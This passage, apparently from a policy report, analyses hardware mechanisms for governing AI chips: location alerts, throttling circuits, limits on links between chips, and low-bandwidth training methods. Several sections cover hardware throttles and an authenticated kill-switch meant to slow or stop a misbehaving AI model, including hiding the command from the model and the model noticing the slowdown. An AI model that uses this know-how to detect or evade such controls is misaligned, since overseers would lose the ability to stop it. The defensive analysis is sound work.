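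*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the measures for the first time. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures. One of the other measures would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, an Nvidia generation newer than the H100, for at least 18 months, which would make smuggled ones more valuable. As of December 4, the negotiated text was expected within days. The provisions described here are from the March version, and the negotiators may have changed them.

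### Nvidia's software and the argument over feasibility

At a hearing on the day of Scott's endorsement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He also said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025 as a voluntary way for customers to monitor their chips across data centers, and confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip was in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This arrangement is alert-only, since the software supplies records and Commerce Department auditors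 act on them. Nvidia has strong leverage over neoclouds because their business depends on its next generation of chips, but it has none over a company that never buys from it directly.

Location records also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent time on accelerators in a third country, and every location check will pass because the chips are where they should be. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access on November 16, arguing that companies could otherwise use such services to get around its restrictions.

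The industry's main public objection has been that chip tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's private view in a November interview with MIT Technology Review. He said the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster is also a cosponsor of the bill, which gives him a reason to present it as practical.

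Foster's account is still plausible. The Action Fund cites working prototypes on H100s and an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced the requirement that neoclouds use its own location software.

The two sides may partly mean different things by "feasible". Trade associations want someone to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before a mandate takes effect. The Action Fund replies that this is circular, because the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. A phased rollout would be one way to get that evidence, and Nvidia's neocloud requirement could serve as one. But neoclouds have to cooperate to keep Nvidia as their supplier, so their experience won't show how well the checks resist an owner trying to defeat them.

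It is also unclear how precisely ping-based checks can locate a chip. The Action Fund says they can place it within about 50 miles (80 kilometers). For a single landmark server to prove this from the speed of light alone, it would have to receive a signed reply in just over half a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign. That requires a landmark close to each data center and very fast signing. Less precise checks can still distinguish Singapore from Beijing, which is often enough for an investigator.

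### The case for stopping at alerts

An alert-only design gives nobody new power over the chip. The Action Fund stresses that software for location checks could not alter performance, so a chip would keep working even after someone moved it. This avoids most of the dispute over kill switches, and foreign customers might more readily accept a chip that American officials can locate than one that those officials can shut down.

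The other main advantage is that mistakes do little harm. A mistaken alert leads to a phone call or perhaps an inspection, and the owner's work continues in the meantime. A regulator can therefore act on evidence that would be too weak to justify anything harsher. For example, it can reasonably ask the owner about a slow reply to a landmark server, which would not justify stopping a data center. False alarms still take up owners' and investigators' time, and they do more harm if the maker holds back orders while it waits for an answer.

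Critics can reply that a report won't restrain buyers beyond the law's reach, and smugglers can choose to sell to them. The Action Fund goes too far when it says that location tracking would prevent diversion, since tracking mainly helps people notice it. The fund also argues that verification would let the United States export more chips to trusted partners. But if officials relax controls because they expect alerts to prevent smuggling, more chips will be available to smugglers, and alerts won't bring back the ones that get through.

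The strength of this objection depends on who the intermediaries are. Alerts should deter resellers with a legitimate business to protect, but not shell companies that exist for a single order. Alerts would probably push smuggling toward shell companies, making it more expensive without ending it.

### Verification-only agreements between countries

Governments could also rely on alerts in a treaty, where no court or regulator has authority over the owner of the chips. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor, distinguish two kinds of agreement. In a ruleset-based agreement, the devices enforce the rules themselves, and the parties update those rules with signed messages. In a verification-based agreement, the devices only supply evidence of whether each country is complying, and the other governments decide how to respond.

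A country that would never let foreigners stop its data centers might accept chips that report violations but keep running. Nuclear safeguards work similarly. The IAEA can inspect a country's facilities and report it to the United Nations Security Council, but it can't shut down a reactor. Other governments then have to agree on sanctions or some other response, and a powerful country may be able to withstand them.

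Reports therefore need to arrive quickly. The IAEA bases its detection goals on how quickly a country could turn diverted material into a weapon. The goal is one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. Similarly, a treaty on AI training would need reports at intervals much shorter than a forbidden run. If a run takes 60 days and the chips report weekly, other governments have at least 53 days to react. With annual inspections alone, the run would probably finish before anyone noticed it.

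Frequent reports are useful only if a government can't falsify them, and a government has far more resources for an attack than a smuggler. According to Ansari, attestation that resists a determined state still requires research and development, and nobody has built the device that Petrie and colleagues propose.

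## Slowing the chip down

Throttling makes a smuggled chip less useful without stopping it, whereas an alert does not reduce its usefulness. After a trigger, the chip runs at reduced speed until a valid authorization restores full speed.

Governments already limit speed in a different way, by letting companies export only slower models. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for some advanced chips bound for China with case-by-case review. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a chip qualifies for this review only if its total processing performance, an official score for computing speed, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Chip companies sometimes design a model to fit under such limits. AMD did this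 for Chinese customers, but US officials said the chip was still too powerful to sell without a license, Fortune (2024) reported.

A permanently slower chip needs no trigger, license or meter, so an owner has no check to defeat. But it is as slow for a hospital as for a weapons laboratory. A chip that is throttled only after a violation runs at full speed for any owner in good standing, but because the hardware is still capable of that speed, an offender who defeats the throttle regains all of it.

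Designers can choose which of a chip's capabilities to restrict and how far, up to a lockout, which disables all of them completely. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip without a valid license could lose only its memory transfers, for example, or all its capabilities, either partly or completely.

### Falling back to 1%

The best-known throttling proposal comes from a 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. As Ansari describes it, a GPU whose operating license expires drops to 1% of its computing performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI development. It leaves open whether a chip that has used up its licensed budget should shut down automatically or undergo "severe slowdowns".

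At 1% speed, a training run that normally takes 60 days would take more than 16 years, so the fallback is effectively a lockout for frontier training. The remaining 1% mainly helps honest owners. A chip that still runs slowly can save a half-finished job, run diagnostics and load a new license, and a technician can tell it apart from a dead one. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, the chip instead halts when its meter reaches zero.

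Ansari adds that the RAND report notes a similarity to Intel On Demand, which Intel already sells. Byrne explains in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* that Intel disables features in certain models of its Sapphire Rapids server processors, and that customers can enable them after buying the processor. Byrne compares this to BMW charging drivers for heated seats already in the car. Intel's documentation describes a license activation process that configures "additional CPU features".

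Intel On Demand is good evidence that a processor in a customer's data center can check a license and change what it does, but much weaker evidence that customers would accept a 1% fallback. An Intel processor without the extra license still works as an ordinary processor, whereas the owner of an accelerator that drops to 1% loses nearly everything they paid for. A closer precedent is Nvidia's software for dividing a GPU among virtual machines, which slows unlicensed users in timed steps.

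### Which part of the chip to slow

The RAND proposal sets a target speed but doesn't specify how a chip would slow itself down. Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues tested ways to do this on a simulated A100, the Nvidia data-center GPU that came before the H100. They were concerned with a different offender, an AI model that misbehaves while running on a chip whose owner may be honest. They wanted the response to get stronger or weaker with the apparent threat. The circuits that slow the chip could also enforce a license.

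A GPU's computing units are so fast that they often have to wait for data, so restricting the supply slows them down. The data comes from a small shared memory inside each core, a larger "L2" cache that all the cores use, and the main memory. The team restricted ten resources in this system, one at a time and in steps, cutting them to as little as one-eighth of normal or, for delays, raising them to as much as eight times normal.

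A language model works in two phases, and the cuts affected them very differently. When the model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once in large matrix multiplications. When it generates text, it produces one token at a time for each user and does little arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. The table shows how much speed a typical matrix multiplication from each phase lost at the deepest cut.

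| What the simulation cut | Loss in prompt processing | Loss in text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Clock of the on-chip network | 87% | 59% |
| Clock of the main memory | 60% | 68% |
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay (8 times longer) | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

Shrinking the L2 cache slows prompt processing, which reuses the same data many times and would have to keep fetching it from the slower main memory. Text generation needs so little of the cache that a smaller one barely matters. Delays in fetching data mainly slow text generation, because it has too little arithmetic to keep a core busy while it waits. Prompt processing has enough other arithmetic to hide the delay.

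A chip with only the delay circuit would therefore process prompts at almost full speed. Which circuit works also depends on how an operator groups requests. As the number of tokens in each multiplication rose from 128 to 4,096, the delay lost its effect and the other cuts began to work, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024 tokens. A throttle meant to slow all language-model work would need at least two of these circuits.

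The team chose four throttlers: L2 size, L2 delay, L2 bandwidth and shared-memory access. They modeled each on a circuit that chip designers already use:

- The size throttler stops new data from entering most of the cache.
- The delay throttler holds each request to the cache in a buffer for a set time.
- The bandwidth throttler limits how often the cache can reply.
- The shared-memory throttler makes several memory banks take turns.

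The throttlers would add little circuitry. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and the size throttler would need 5,120 of them, the bandwidth throttler 10,400 and the delay throttler 10,680. The shared-memory throttler needs none. Even the largest would use only a few hundred thousand transistors on a chip with tens of billions.

Each throttler changes its setting in one clock cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. In prompt processing, settling took about 5,000 cycles for shared memory, up to 7,000 for L2 bandwidth and about 80,000 for L2 size. L2 size took the longest because data already in the cache stays usable until something replaces it. At the A100's clock speed of 1.41 gigahertz, 80,000 cycles last 57 microseconds. (Ma and Forzani give 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error by a factor of 1,000.) All three throttlers are fast enough for governance,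 where the alternative is an inspector who arrives weeks later.

The main difference between these results and the RAND proposal is how far the chip slows down. None of the published cuts brings a chip close to 1% of its normal speed. An 80% loss leaves it at one-fifth, which is twenty times faster than a chip at 1%. Most pairs of cuts slowed the chip less than multiplying their separate effects would predict, because the tighter bottleneck already limits the speed. Two cuts that each halve the speed would therefore usually leave more than a quarter of it. A few pairs had a larger combined effect. For example, a smaller L2 cache sends more requests to the main memory, so slowing the main memory as well has a greater effect.

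The team also added up simulated running times for the main operations in three open models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and found the same pattern. All of these tests simulated running a model, not training one. Training also relies on large matrix multiplications, so cutting the cache size would probably slow it too, but this needs testing. Ma and Forzani also argue that an AI or a programmer could recover little speed by rewriting the software, because the programs they used already adapt to the hardware. That needs testing too, since they did not have anyone try to rewrite the software.

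### Other work on the same chip

When a trigger arrives, a chip may be running other programs, such as a weather model or a hospital's image processing. In tests on six sample programs from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion, the three L2 throttlers slowed the programs far less than they slowed the language models. The shared-memory throttler was nearly as selective, but it also slowed one physics simulation that depends on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores, the simplest way to cut its computing power, slowed nearly everything together.

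The team decided against slowing the chip's clocks because that would also slow non-AI work, even though slowing the on-chip network's clock caused the largest loss in the table. That is a good reason when a suspicious AI program triggers the throttle and the other users have done nothing wrong. After a license expires, though, the whole chip is unauthorized, and a throttle that spares most non-AI work would let a smuggler run military simulations. Slowing the clocks may be better in that case, and it would be easier to engineer because GPUs already adjust their clocks to save power.

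### Authenticating the command

A chip that accepts throttling commands from outside must be able to reject forged ones. Forzani (2026) designed a module for this in a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*. The module scans the data that the GPU writes to memory for a 64-byte encrypted message from a trusted monitor. It checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject replayed messages. A valid message disables or throttles the computing units, and another can restore them.

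Forzani wrote the module in a hardware description language and verified it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. This is further than most proposals have got, but it is not a manufactured chip. Checking a message takes about 1,376 cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the A100's speed, and the cryptographic circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

The thesis also describes an attempt to hide the command from the AI model itself by encoding it in ordinary-looking sentences. This worked less well, because a statistical test of how natural the text is could detect the sentences.

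The design has two weaknesses as a response to smuggling. The monitor and the chip share one secret key, so a thief who gets it from either could forge commands, whereas a chip that checks signed licenses stores no key that could forge them. Whoever holds a smuggled chip can also block the command, as with any remote stop signal, so an expiring license would have to trigger the throttle instead. Forzani's trigger suits a data center whose operator cooperates but does not fully trust the AI running there.

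### How many slow chips replace a fast one

An offender can make up for lost speed with more chips. If each chip runs at a fraction f of its full speed, it takes 1/f chips to do the work of one at full speed. The table assumes a frontier cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its last column shows the effect of the same throttle on 660,000 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled computing power in China.

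| Speed left, f | Chips to replace one | Chips to match 100,000 H100s | What 660,000 smuggled H100s would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 200,000 | 330,000 |
| 20% | 5 | 500,000 | 132,000 |
| 12.5% | 8 | 800,000 | 82,500 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 million | 6,600 |

The smuggled chips would still be enough for three frontier clusters at half speed, but for less than a tenth of one at 1% speed. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips to China, which would provide about four times as much computing power as the country could manufacture for itself this year. Matching one frontier cluster at 1% speed would take ten million chips, ten times as many as that estimate.

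Suppose an offender can obtain S chips and a forbidden training run needs N chips at full speed. Throttling the chips to a fraction f of full speed blocks the run only if f is less than N/S. With 660,000 smuggled chips and a run that needs 100,000, f has to be below about 15%, so neither half speed nor the one-fifth speed in the Princeton simulation would be slow enough. This assumes that one organization holds all the smuggled chips, which is unlikely. If a company held 200,000 of them, any throttle below half speed would block the run.

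The extra chips also need electricity. If a chip throttled to a share f of its normal speed draws a share p of its normal power, the same work takes p/f times as much energy. A chip that draws 70% of its usual power at half speed would use 40% more energy for a given job, and one that still draws 10% at 1% speed would use ten times as much. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Ten million throttled to 1% speed would need about 700 megawatts if each still drew 10% of its normal power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large-scale AI development is detectable because it takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of power. An offender who made up for a deep throttle by adding chips would therefore be easier to find.

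The network grows too, since 1/f times as many chips need 1/f times as many connections. Splitting a job among more chips reduces each chip's arithmetic by more than it reduces the data each chip has to exchange, so the job usually needs somewhat more than 1/f times as many chips.

A throttle that slows only part of a job is easier to offset with extra chips. If it slows a share s of the job's normal running time to a fraction f of full speed, the job runs at 1/((1 − s) + s/f) of its normal speed. For example, suppose a company's chips normally spend half their time on prompts and half on generating text, and the throttle cuts only text generation to 20% of full speed. The job then runs at 1/(0.5 + 2.5), or one-third, of its normal speed, so the company needs three throttled chips to match one unthrottled chip, instead of the five it would need if the throttle slowed everything to 20%. The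 number of chips needed depends on the overall speed of the offender's own job, which may be much higher than the speed a designer advertises.

Slowing a chip mildly raises an offender's costs but doesn't stop the work if they can buy more chips or wait longer. If a smuggled chip costs $40,000, running it at half speed raises the price of one chip's work to $80,000. A laboratory that can't buy chips legally might well pay that, but probably not the $4 million it would cost at 1% speed. Someone who already has the chips has already spent the purchase price, so the chips are worth running as long as the results are worth more than the electricity and space.

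Delaying a violator can be more useful than costing them money. A 60-day run takes 120 days at half speed, giving investigators two more months to find it. Ma and Forzani make a similar argument about a misbehaving AI, which must either work more slowly or switch to a weaker model. But slowing chips works less well against small jobs. A forbidden job that needs one chip for a day takes only 100 days at 1% speed, or one day on 100 slowed chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments will probably need other tools for dangerous uses of AI that require little computing power.

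### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried detecting a workload and slowing it down. In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying up graphics cards because faster cards earned them more cryptocurrency. To keep cards available for gamers, Nvidia introduced the GeForce RTX 3060 in February with a limiter that halved the card's speed when it detected Ethereum mining. According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, the card dropped from about 40–45 million hashes (the calculations used in mining) per second to 20–25 million. Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware kept anyone from removing the limit.

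Nvidia itself broke the protection after about a month. Smith (2021) reported in mid-March, in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, that the company had released a driver without the limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*, Nvidia explained that a developer driver had "inadvertently included" code for internal use that removed the limiter. The company withdrew the driver, but could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

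Makers of governed AI chips would face the same risk, because their engineers also need a way to test chips at full speed. One leaked file unlocked the mining cards because the same driver worked on all of them. An unlocking message that works on only one chip, like the licenses in Petrie's design, would do far less damage if it leaked.

Nvidia kept using the limiter after the leak, and some later cards, including the RTX 3080 Ti, were available only with it. Miners found workarounds for these too. In October 2022, the company reportedly removed the limit from the RTX 30 series in driver 522.25, and TechPowerUp noted that the release notes didn't mention it. Digital Trends asked whether Nvidia had done this because mining no longer mattered or because it wanted to sell off old cards. Either is plausible, since Ethereum had stopped using mining a month earlier. In both cases, Nvidia kept the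 limit only while it had a business reason to, so a throttle that reduces its maker's sales would need to be required by law.

Detecting Ethereum mining in 2021 was easier than detecting AI work would be. Every miner had to compute the same function, while AI developers can restructure their programs as they like. Ansari mentions one possible sign of AI work, the ratio of multiply-accumulate operations (the basic step in matrix multiplication) to all instructions. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. The mining limiter therefore mostly shows that enforcement can fail even when the workload is easy to define.

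### Declared and silent throttling

A chip that slows down can report the reason to its owner or give no reason. Petrie's 2024 design reports the reason, although it halts the chip rather than slowing it. The chip sends an error message saying that it has no license and requests more licenses, so an honest owner can fix the problem the same day.

Silent throttling might lead someone with a smuggled chip to think it is faulty and spend weeks replacing parts, without learning which check it failed. But an honest owner whose chip was throttled by mistake would waste the same weeks, and one slow chip can delay a whole training job. Silent throttling would also make every ordinary fault look like a possible government intervention, which could put off honest buyers.

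If a chip slowed down without telling its owner, the owner would probably notice soon. When Nvidia removed the mining limit without announcing it, the owner of an RTX 3080 Ti noticed because a benchmark program showed 112 million hashes per second, double the usual rate. Companies that run AI clusters measure performance much more carefully. The Princeton throttlers have no interface that software can see, which is meant to stop programs from switching them off, but Ma and Forzani accept that an AI might observe the drop in speed.

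A regulator can realistically keep only the evidence secret. The chip could report that it is throttled, by how much, and whom to contact, without revealing which signal triggered the throttling. On a rented chip, that notice should reach the customer as well as the cloud company. Otherwise, a customer paying by the hour for a chip running at 1% speed would pay 100 times the normal price for the same work without knowing why.

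## Limiting the connections between chips

A chip that fails a check could also keep its full computing speed but lose its fast links to other chips. Its owner could still use it for small jobs but couldn't combine it with thousands of others to train a frontier model. This is a more targeted response than slowing the chip's computation. But its effect depends on how much communication between chips is needed for training, and researchers have been reducing that amount quickly.

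### Why large training runs need fast links

In each training step, the cluster runs a batch of data through the model and calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) that shows how to change that parameter to reduce errors. Developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. Every group has to take part in every step, so one slow or broken chip can delay the whole cluster, as Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

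Chips within a group communicate even more. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece and passes intermediate results to the others many times per step. Designs for limiting connections therefore usually keep fast links within a small pod of chips and restrict only the traffic that leaves the pod.

A pod of 256 H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, has about 20 terabytes in total, enough to run a model with several trillion parameters. Running a model takes little outside communication because the questions and answers are only text, so a connection limit would barely affect someone who uses smuggled chips to run an existing model. Training is much harder to do in a pod, because a run that takes 100,000 chips 60 days would take 256 chips about 64 years.

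### The fixed set

In a fixed set, the maker decides at the factory which chips belong together in a pod. Each device in the pod holds a private key and proves its identity to the others with a signature. The devices exchange data at full speed only with each other, and all other data passes through a slow connection. The chips also check for altered firmware and extra chips, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chips should stop working if they find either.

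The US Commerce Department's export-control office asked for public comments on this idea in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators whose data exchange with the outside was capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Limiting one direction could be enough because a pod must both send and receive data to synchronize a model. The department was considering exempting such products from its controls on advanced chips, since they would still allow training at a "small or medium scale". It also asked how long they would take to bring to market and whether anyone would buy them.

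A data center could impose a similar limit without new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using slower cables between pods or physically separating them, and cites an estimate that this would take less than a year of further research. But inspectors would have to keep checking the cables, and the limit would no longer apply once someone moved the chips to another building.

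### The adjustable cap

An adjustable cap lets the permitted cluster size change after the sale. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. Each chip has a cryptographic identity.
2. Before two chips exchange data, each checks the other's identity.
3. Each chip limits how many others it will communicate with, and only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change that number.
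4. The chip checks the cap periodically. If the regulator has lowered it, the chip restricts or shuts down its connections.

Limiting how many others each chip can connect to doesn't necessarily limit the size of the cluster. If every chip may connect to eight others, and each of those to eight more, data can still travel across thousands of chips. The regulator needs to cap the size of the whole cluster, which is difficult because each chip has information only about the chips it connects to directly.

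Encryption could solve this problem. Each chip would encrypt everything it sends over its links, and a key server would give the same key to no more than the permitted number of chips. Any other chip would receive only unreadable data, even if someone connected it by cable. If the keys also expired each week, a regulator could lower the permitted number by issuing the next keys to smaller groups. If no new keys were issued, the links would stop working, but the chips could still compute.

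The H100 can already encrypt traffic between the chip and its host computer, but it would probably need similar circuits for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Owners may want these circuits anyway, because they would stop a thief from copying a model by tapping the cables. O'Gara and colleagues also mention occasional random identity checks as a less secure fallback for chips without the circuits. A simpler alternative would limit the speed of the connections rather than the number of chips in a group. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts the traffic on its links, and that added logic could enforce a maximum speed set by a license.

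A fixed set applies from the day of sale, whether or not the owner has done anything wrong. An adjustable cap can also be lowered in response to a trigger. For example, a company in good standing might have a cap of 100,000 chips, which drops to 256 if its license lapses. A maker could build pods that lose their fast outside links only after a failed check, but that would amount to an adjustable cap with two settings.

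### What a limit of 1 GB/s does

A model with 70 billion parameters has a 140 GB gradient if each number takes 2 bytes. Sending that gradient takes 2.8 seconds at 50 GB/s, about the speed of the network port that serves a single H100 in many clusters, and 140 seconds at 1 GB/s.

The real reduction is larger, because the proposed limit applies to the whole pod. If each of 256 chips had a 50 GB/s port, the pod could normally exchange 12,800 GB/s with the outside.

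If a step takes 10 seconds of computing, waiting 140 seconds after each one makes training take 15 times as long. But the pods don't have to synchronize after every step. If they synchronize every 100 steps, the average delay at 1 GB/s falls to 1.4 seconds per step, and training takes 14% longer. The table also shows the effect of compressing each number from 16 bits to 4.

| Outside link of each pod | Delay per step, synchronizing every step | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, 4-bit numbers |
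|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s | 2.8 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | 140 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| 0.25 GB/s | 9 minutes | 5.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 0.0125 GB/s | 3 hours | 112 seconds | 28 seconds |

These figures count one transfer of the data. Some methods of averaging need about two, which would double the delays.

### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2023, a month after the Commerce Department's request, has pods synchronize less often. Each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The pods then average their total changes, and an additional optimization step uses that average to update the shared model. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the main question is how much this harms the final model.

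*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) gives an example of how very slow links hinder training. The experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight machines. With links of 100 megabits per second (0.0125 GB/s), the machines spent only 36% of their time computing when they synchronized every 100 steps. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps raised this to 85%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, increased from 18.7 to 28.2.

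Compression can help without such a large loss. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), which tested a small language model on two machines that synchronized every 128 steps, compression cut total traffic from 94 GB to 6.7 GB and raised perplexity from 35.4 to 35.5. Perplexity was 34.1 when the machines synchronized at every step.

Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets each pod continue computing during an exchange. It divides the model into 24 pieces and synchronizes one piece per step, which spreads out the traffic. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each step would send about 5.8 GB, or 1.5 GB with 4-bit numbers. A 1 GB/s link would take about 1.5 seconds to send the compressed piece, so it wouldn't delay steps that take longer than that.

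Douillard and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters and found similar quality with about 100 times less bandwidth. One model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. Compressing the updates to 4 bits raised a smaller model's error by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (0.25 to 0.6 GB/s), which is less than the 2023 proposal would have allowed.

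The largest model in this group of experiments is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained over the internet with volunteers who could join or leave at any time. It has 72 billion parameters, almost the same number as in the worked example. Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing for about 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model with only 10 billion parameters, the figure was about 82%.

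In the Covenant-72B training run, each participant sends only one in 64 of the numbers in each update and saves the rest to add to later updates. Each participant therefore sends about 2 GB per exchange and receives about 37 GB from the other 19. Receiving that in 70 seconds takes about 0.5 GB/s, roughly eight times the 500 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues give as their limit, though that limit may apply separately to each of a participant's eight GPUs. Either way, the run would have fit within 1 GB/s.

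The model performed close to the level of centrally trained models of similar size. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind today's best models. The two models also used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links.

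### How much a connection limit can still do

These results refute the simplest argument for a 1 GB/s limit, that pods can't train a good model together over slow links. But they don't show that an offender could combine enough pods to match a frontier cluster. Covenant-72B had at most 20 participants contributing at once, usually with eight GPUs each, or about 160 GPUs in total. That many would fit inside a single 256-chip pod, where the limit wouldn't apply.

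By contrast, reaching 100,000 chips would take about 390 such pods. If each one downloaded every other pod's 2 GB update, as in Covenant-72B, a single exchange would take about 13 minutes at 1 GB/s. For a model with a trillion parameters, it would take about three hours. A central server that averages the updates and returns one result, as in Google's design, would avoid much of this traffic. Training more separate copies may also reduce the model's quality. Douillard and colleagues found slightly worse results with 16 copies than with eight, though they expect larger models and more training data to reduce the gap.

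A limit of 1 GB/s would therefore probably not stop an offender with 20 pods, or about 5,000 chips, but it might still make a 100,000-chip run slower, riskier or less efficient. The limit will probably become less effective over time, because developers have commercial reasons to improve these methods. For example, Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to stop a failure in one part of a cluster from halting the rest. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, the method kept the cluster productive 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue without the failed sections.

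A regulator could respond by making the pods smaller. With eight chips per pod, a 100,000-chip run would need 12,500 pods, and a trillion-parameter model wouldn't fit in one. However, *Agora* (2026) describes a way to split a single model across slow links, so that each participant holds only one stage. Pluralis Research used this method to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days on 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs connected through the internet. That model is very small by current standards, but the method would weaken the case for relying on smaller pods.

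Tightening the bandwidth limit would make communication harder but also slow ordinary work. Loading a 2-terabyte model into a pod takes 33 minutes at 1 GB/s and more than two days at 10 MB/s. A tight limit on outgoing data alone might be better. A pod that answers questions in text sends out very little data, and it could still load models and training data quickly. At 1 MB/s, a compressed 2 GB update like Covenant-72B's would take 33 minutes to leave the pod, longer than the 20 minutes of training that produced it. The limit would be much more restrictive for owners who generate video or need to save large models elsewhere.

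Another weakness is that an owner might need to defeat the limit on only a few devices to connect separate pods, but would have to defeat a license on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues also expect decentralized training to weaken connection limits more than licensing or location checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that limit total computation. This is sensible for limits aimed at training, because a usage allowance counts the same work whether the chips are in one building or twenty.

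### Costs to legitimate clusters

An honest company that loses its fast links partway through a training run may have to stop the run, even though its individual pods still work. The chips should therefore finish saving the model before the limit takes effect, or the company could lose all the work since its last saved copy. The company can still use the pods separately to run models or smaller experiments, so a mistaken connection limit does less harm than a mistaken lockout.

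Replacing a broken chip is harder with a fixed set, because the new chip isn't on the pod's original list. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether the list can be updated securely. One possibility is for the maker to sign a message that adds the new chip and permanently removes the old one, so the total never rises. The maker could also include a few authorized spares in each pod. With an adjustable cap, a technician would need only a new key for the replacement, but a key-server outage could leave a repaired machine idle.

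Mixed equipment is harder to govern. Data centers use different network layouts and buy accelerators, switches and management software from several suppliers. Chips from different companies would need a shared standard to check each other's identities, and older chips may have no suitable identity. Banning them from the cluster would waste useful hardware, while allowing them in would leave a gap in the limit on connections. This problem may grow as low-communication methods make it easier to combine different chips. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two types of Google chip. The slowest groups of chips ran 18% behind the fastest, but the model was no worse than a version that waited for every group.

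Connection limits could hurt scientific computing more than AI. A weather model divides the atmosphere among many processors, and each needs its neighbors' latest results to calculate the edges of its own region. An AI developer can train copies of a model separately for 30 or 100 steps and then average them, but a weather forecaster can't usually work with values that are 100 steps old. A strict limit might therefore stop a weather simulation while only slowing the AI training it was meant to prevent. An adjustable cap would let a regulator give a weather center a higher limit, but the regulator would also need some way to check that the center wasn't using it to train AI.

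## Locking the chip until it is authorized again

A connection limit still lets each pod compute, which is enough for someone who only wants to run an existing model. A lockout prevents that too, because the chip does no work until it receives a valid authorization. It then returns to full speed.

### Operating licenses

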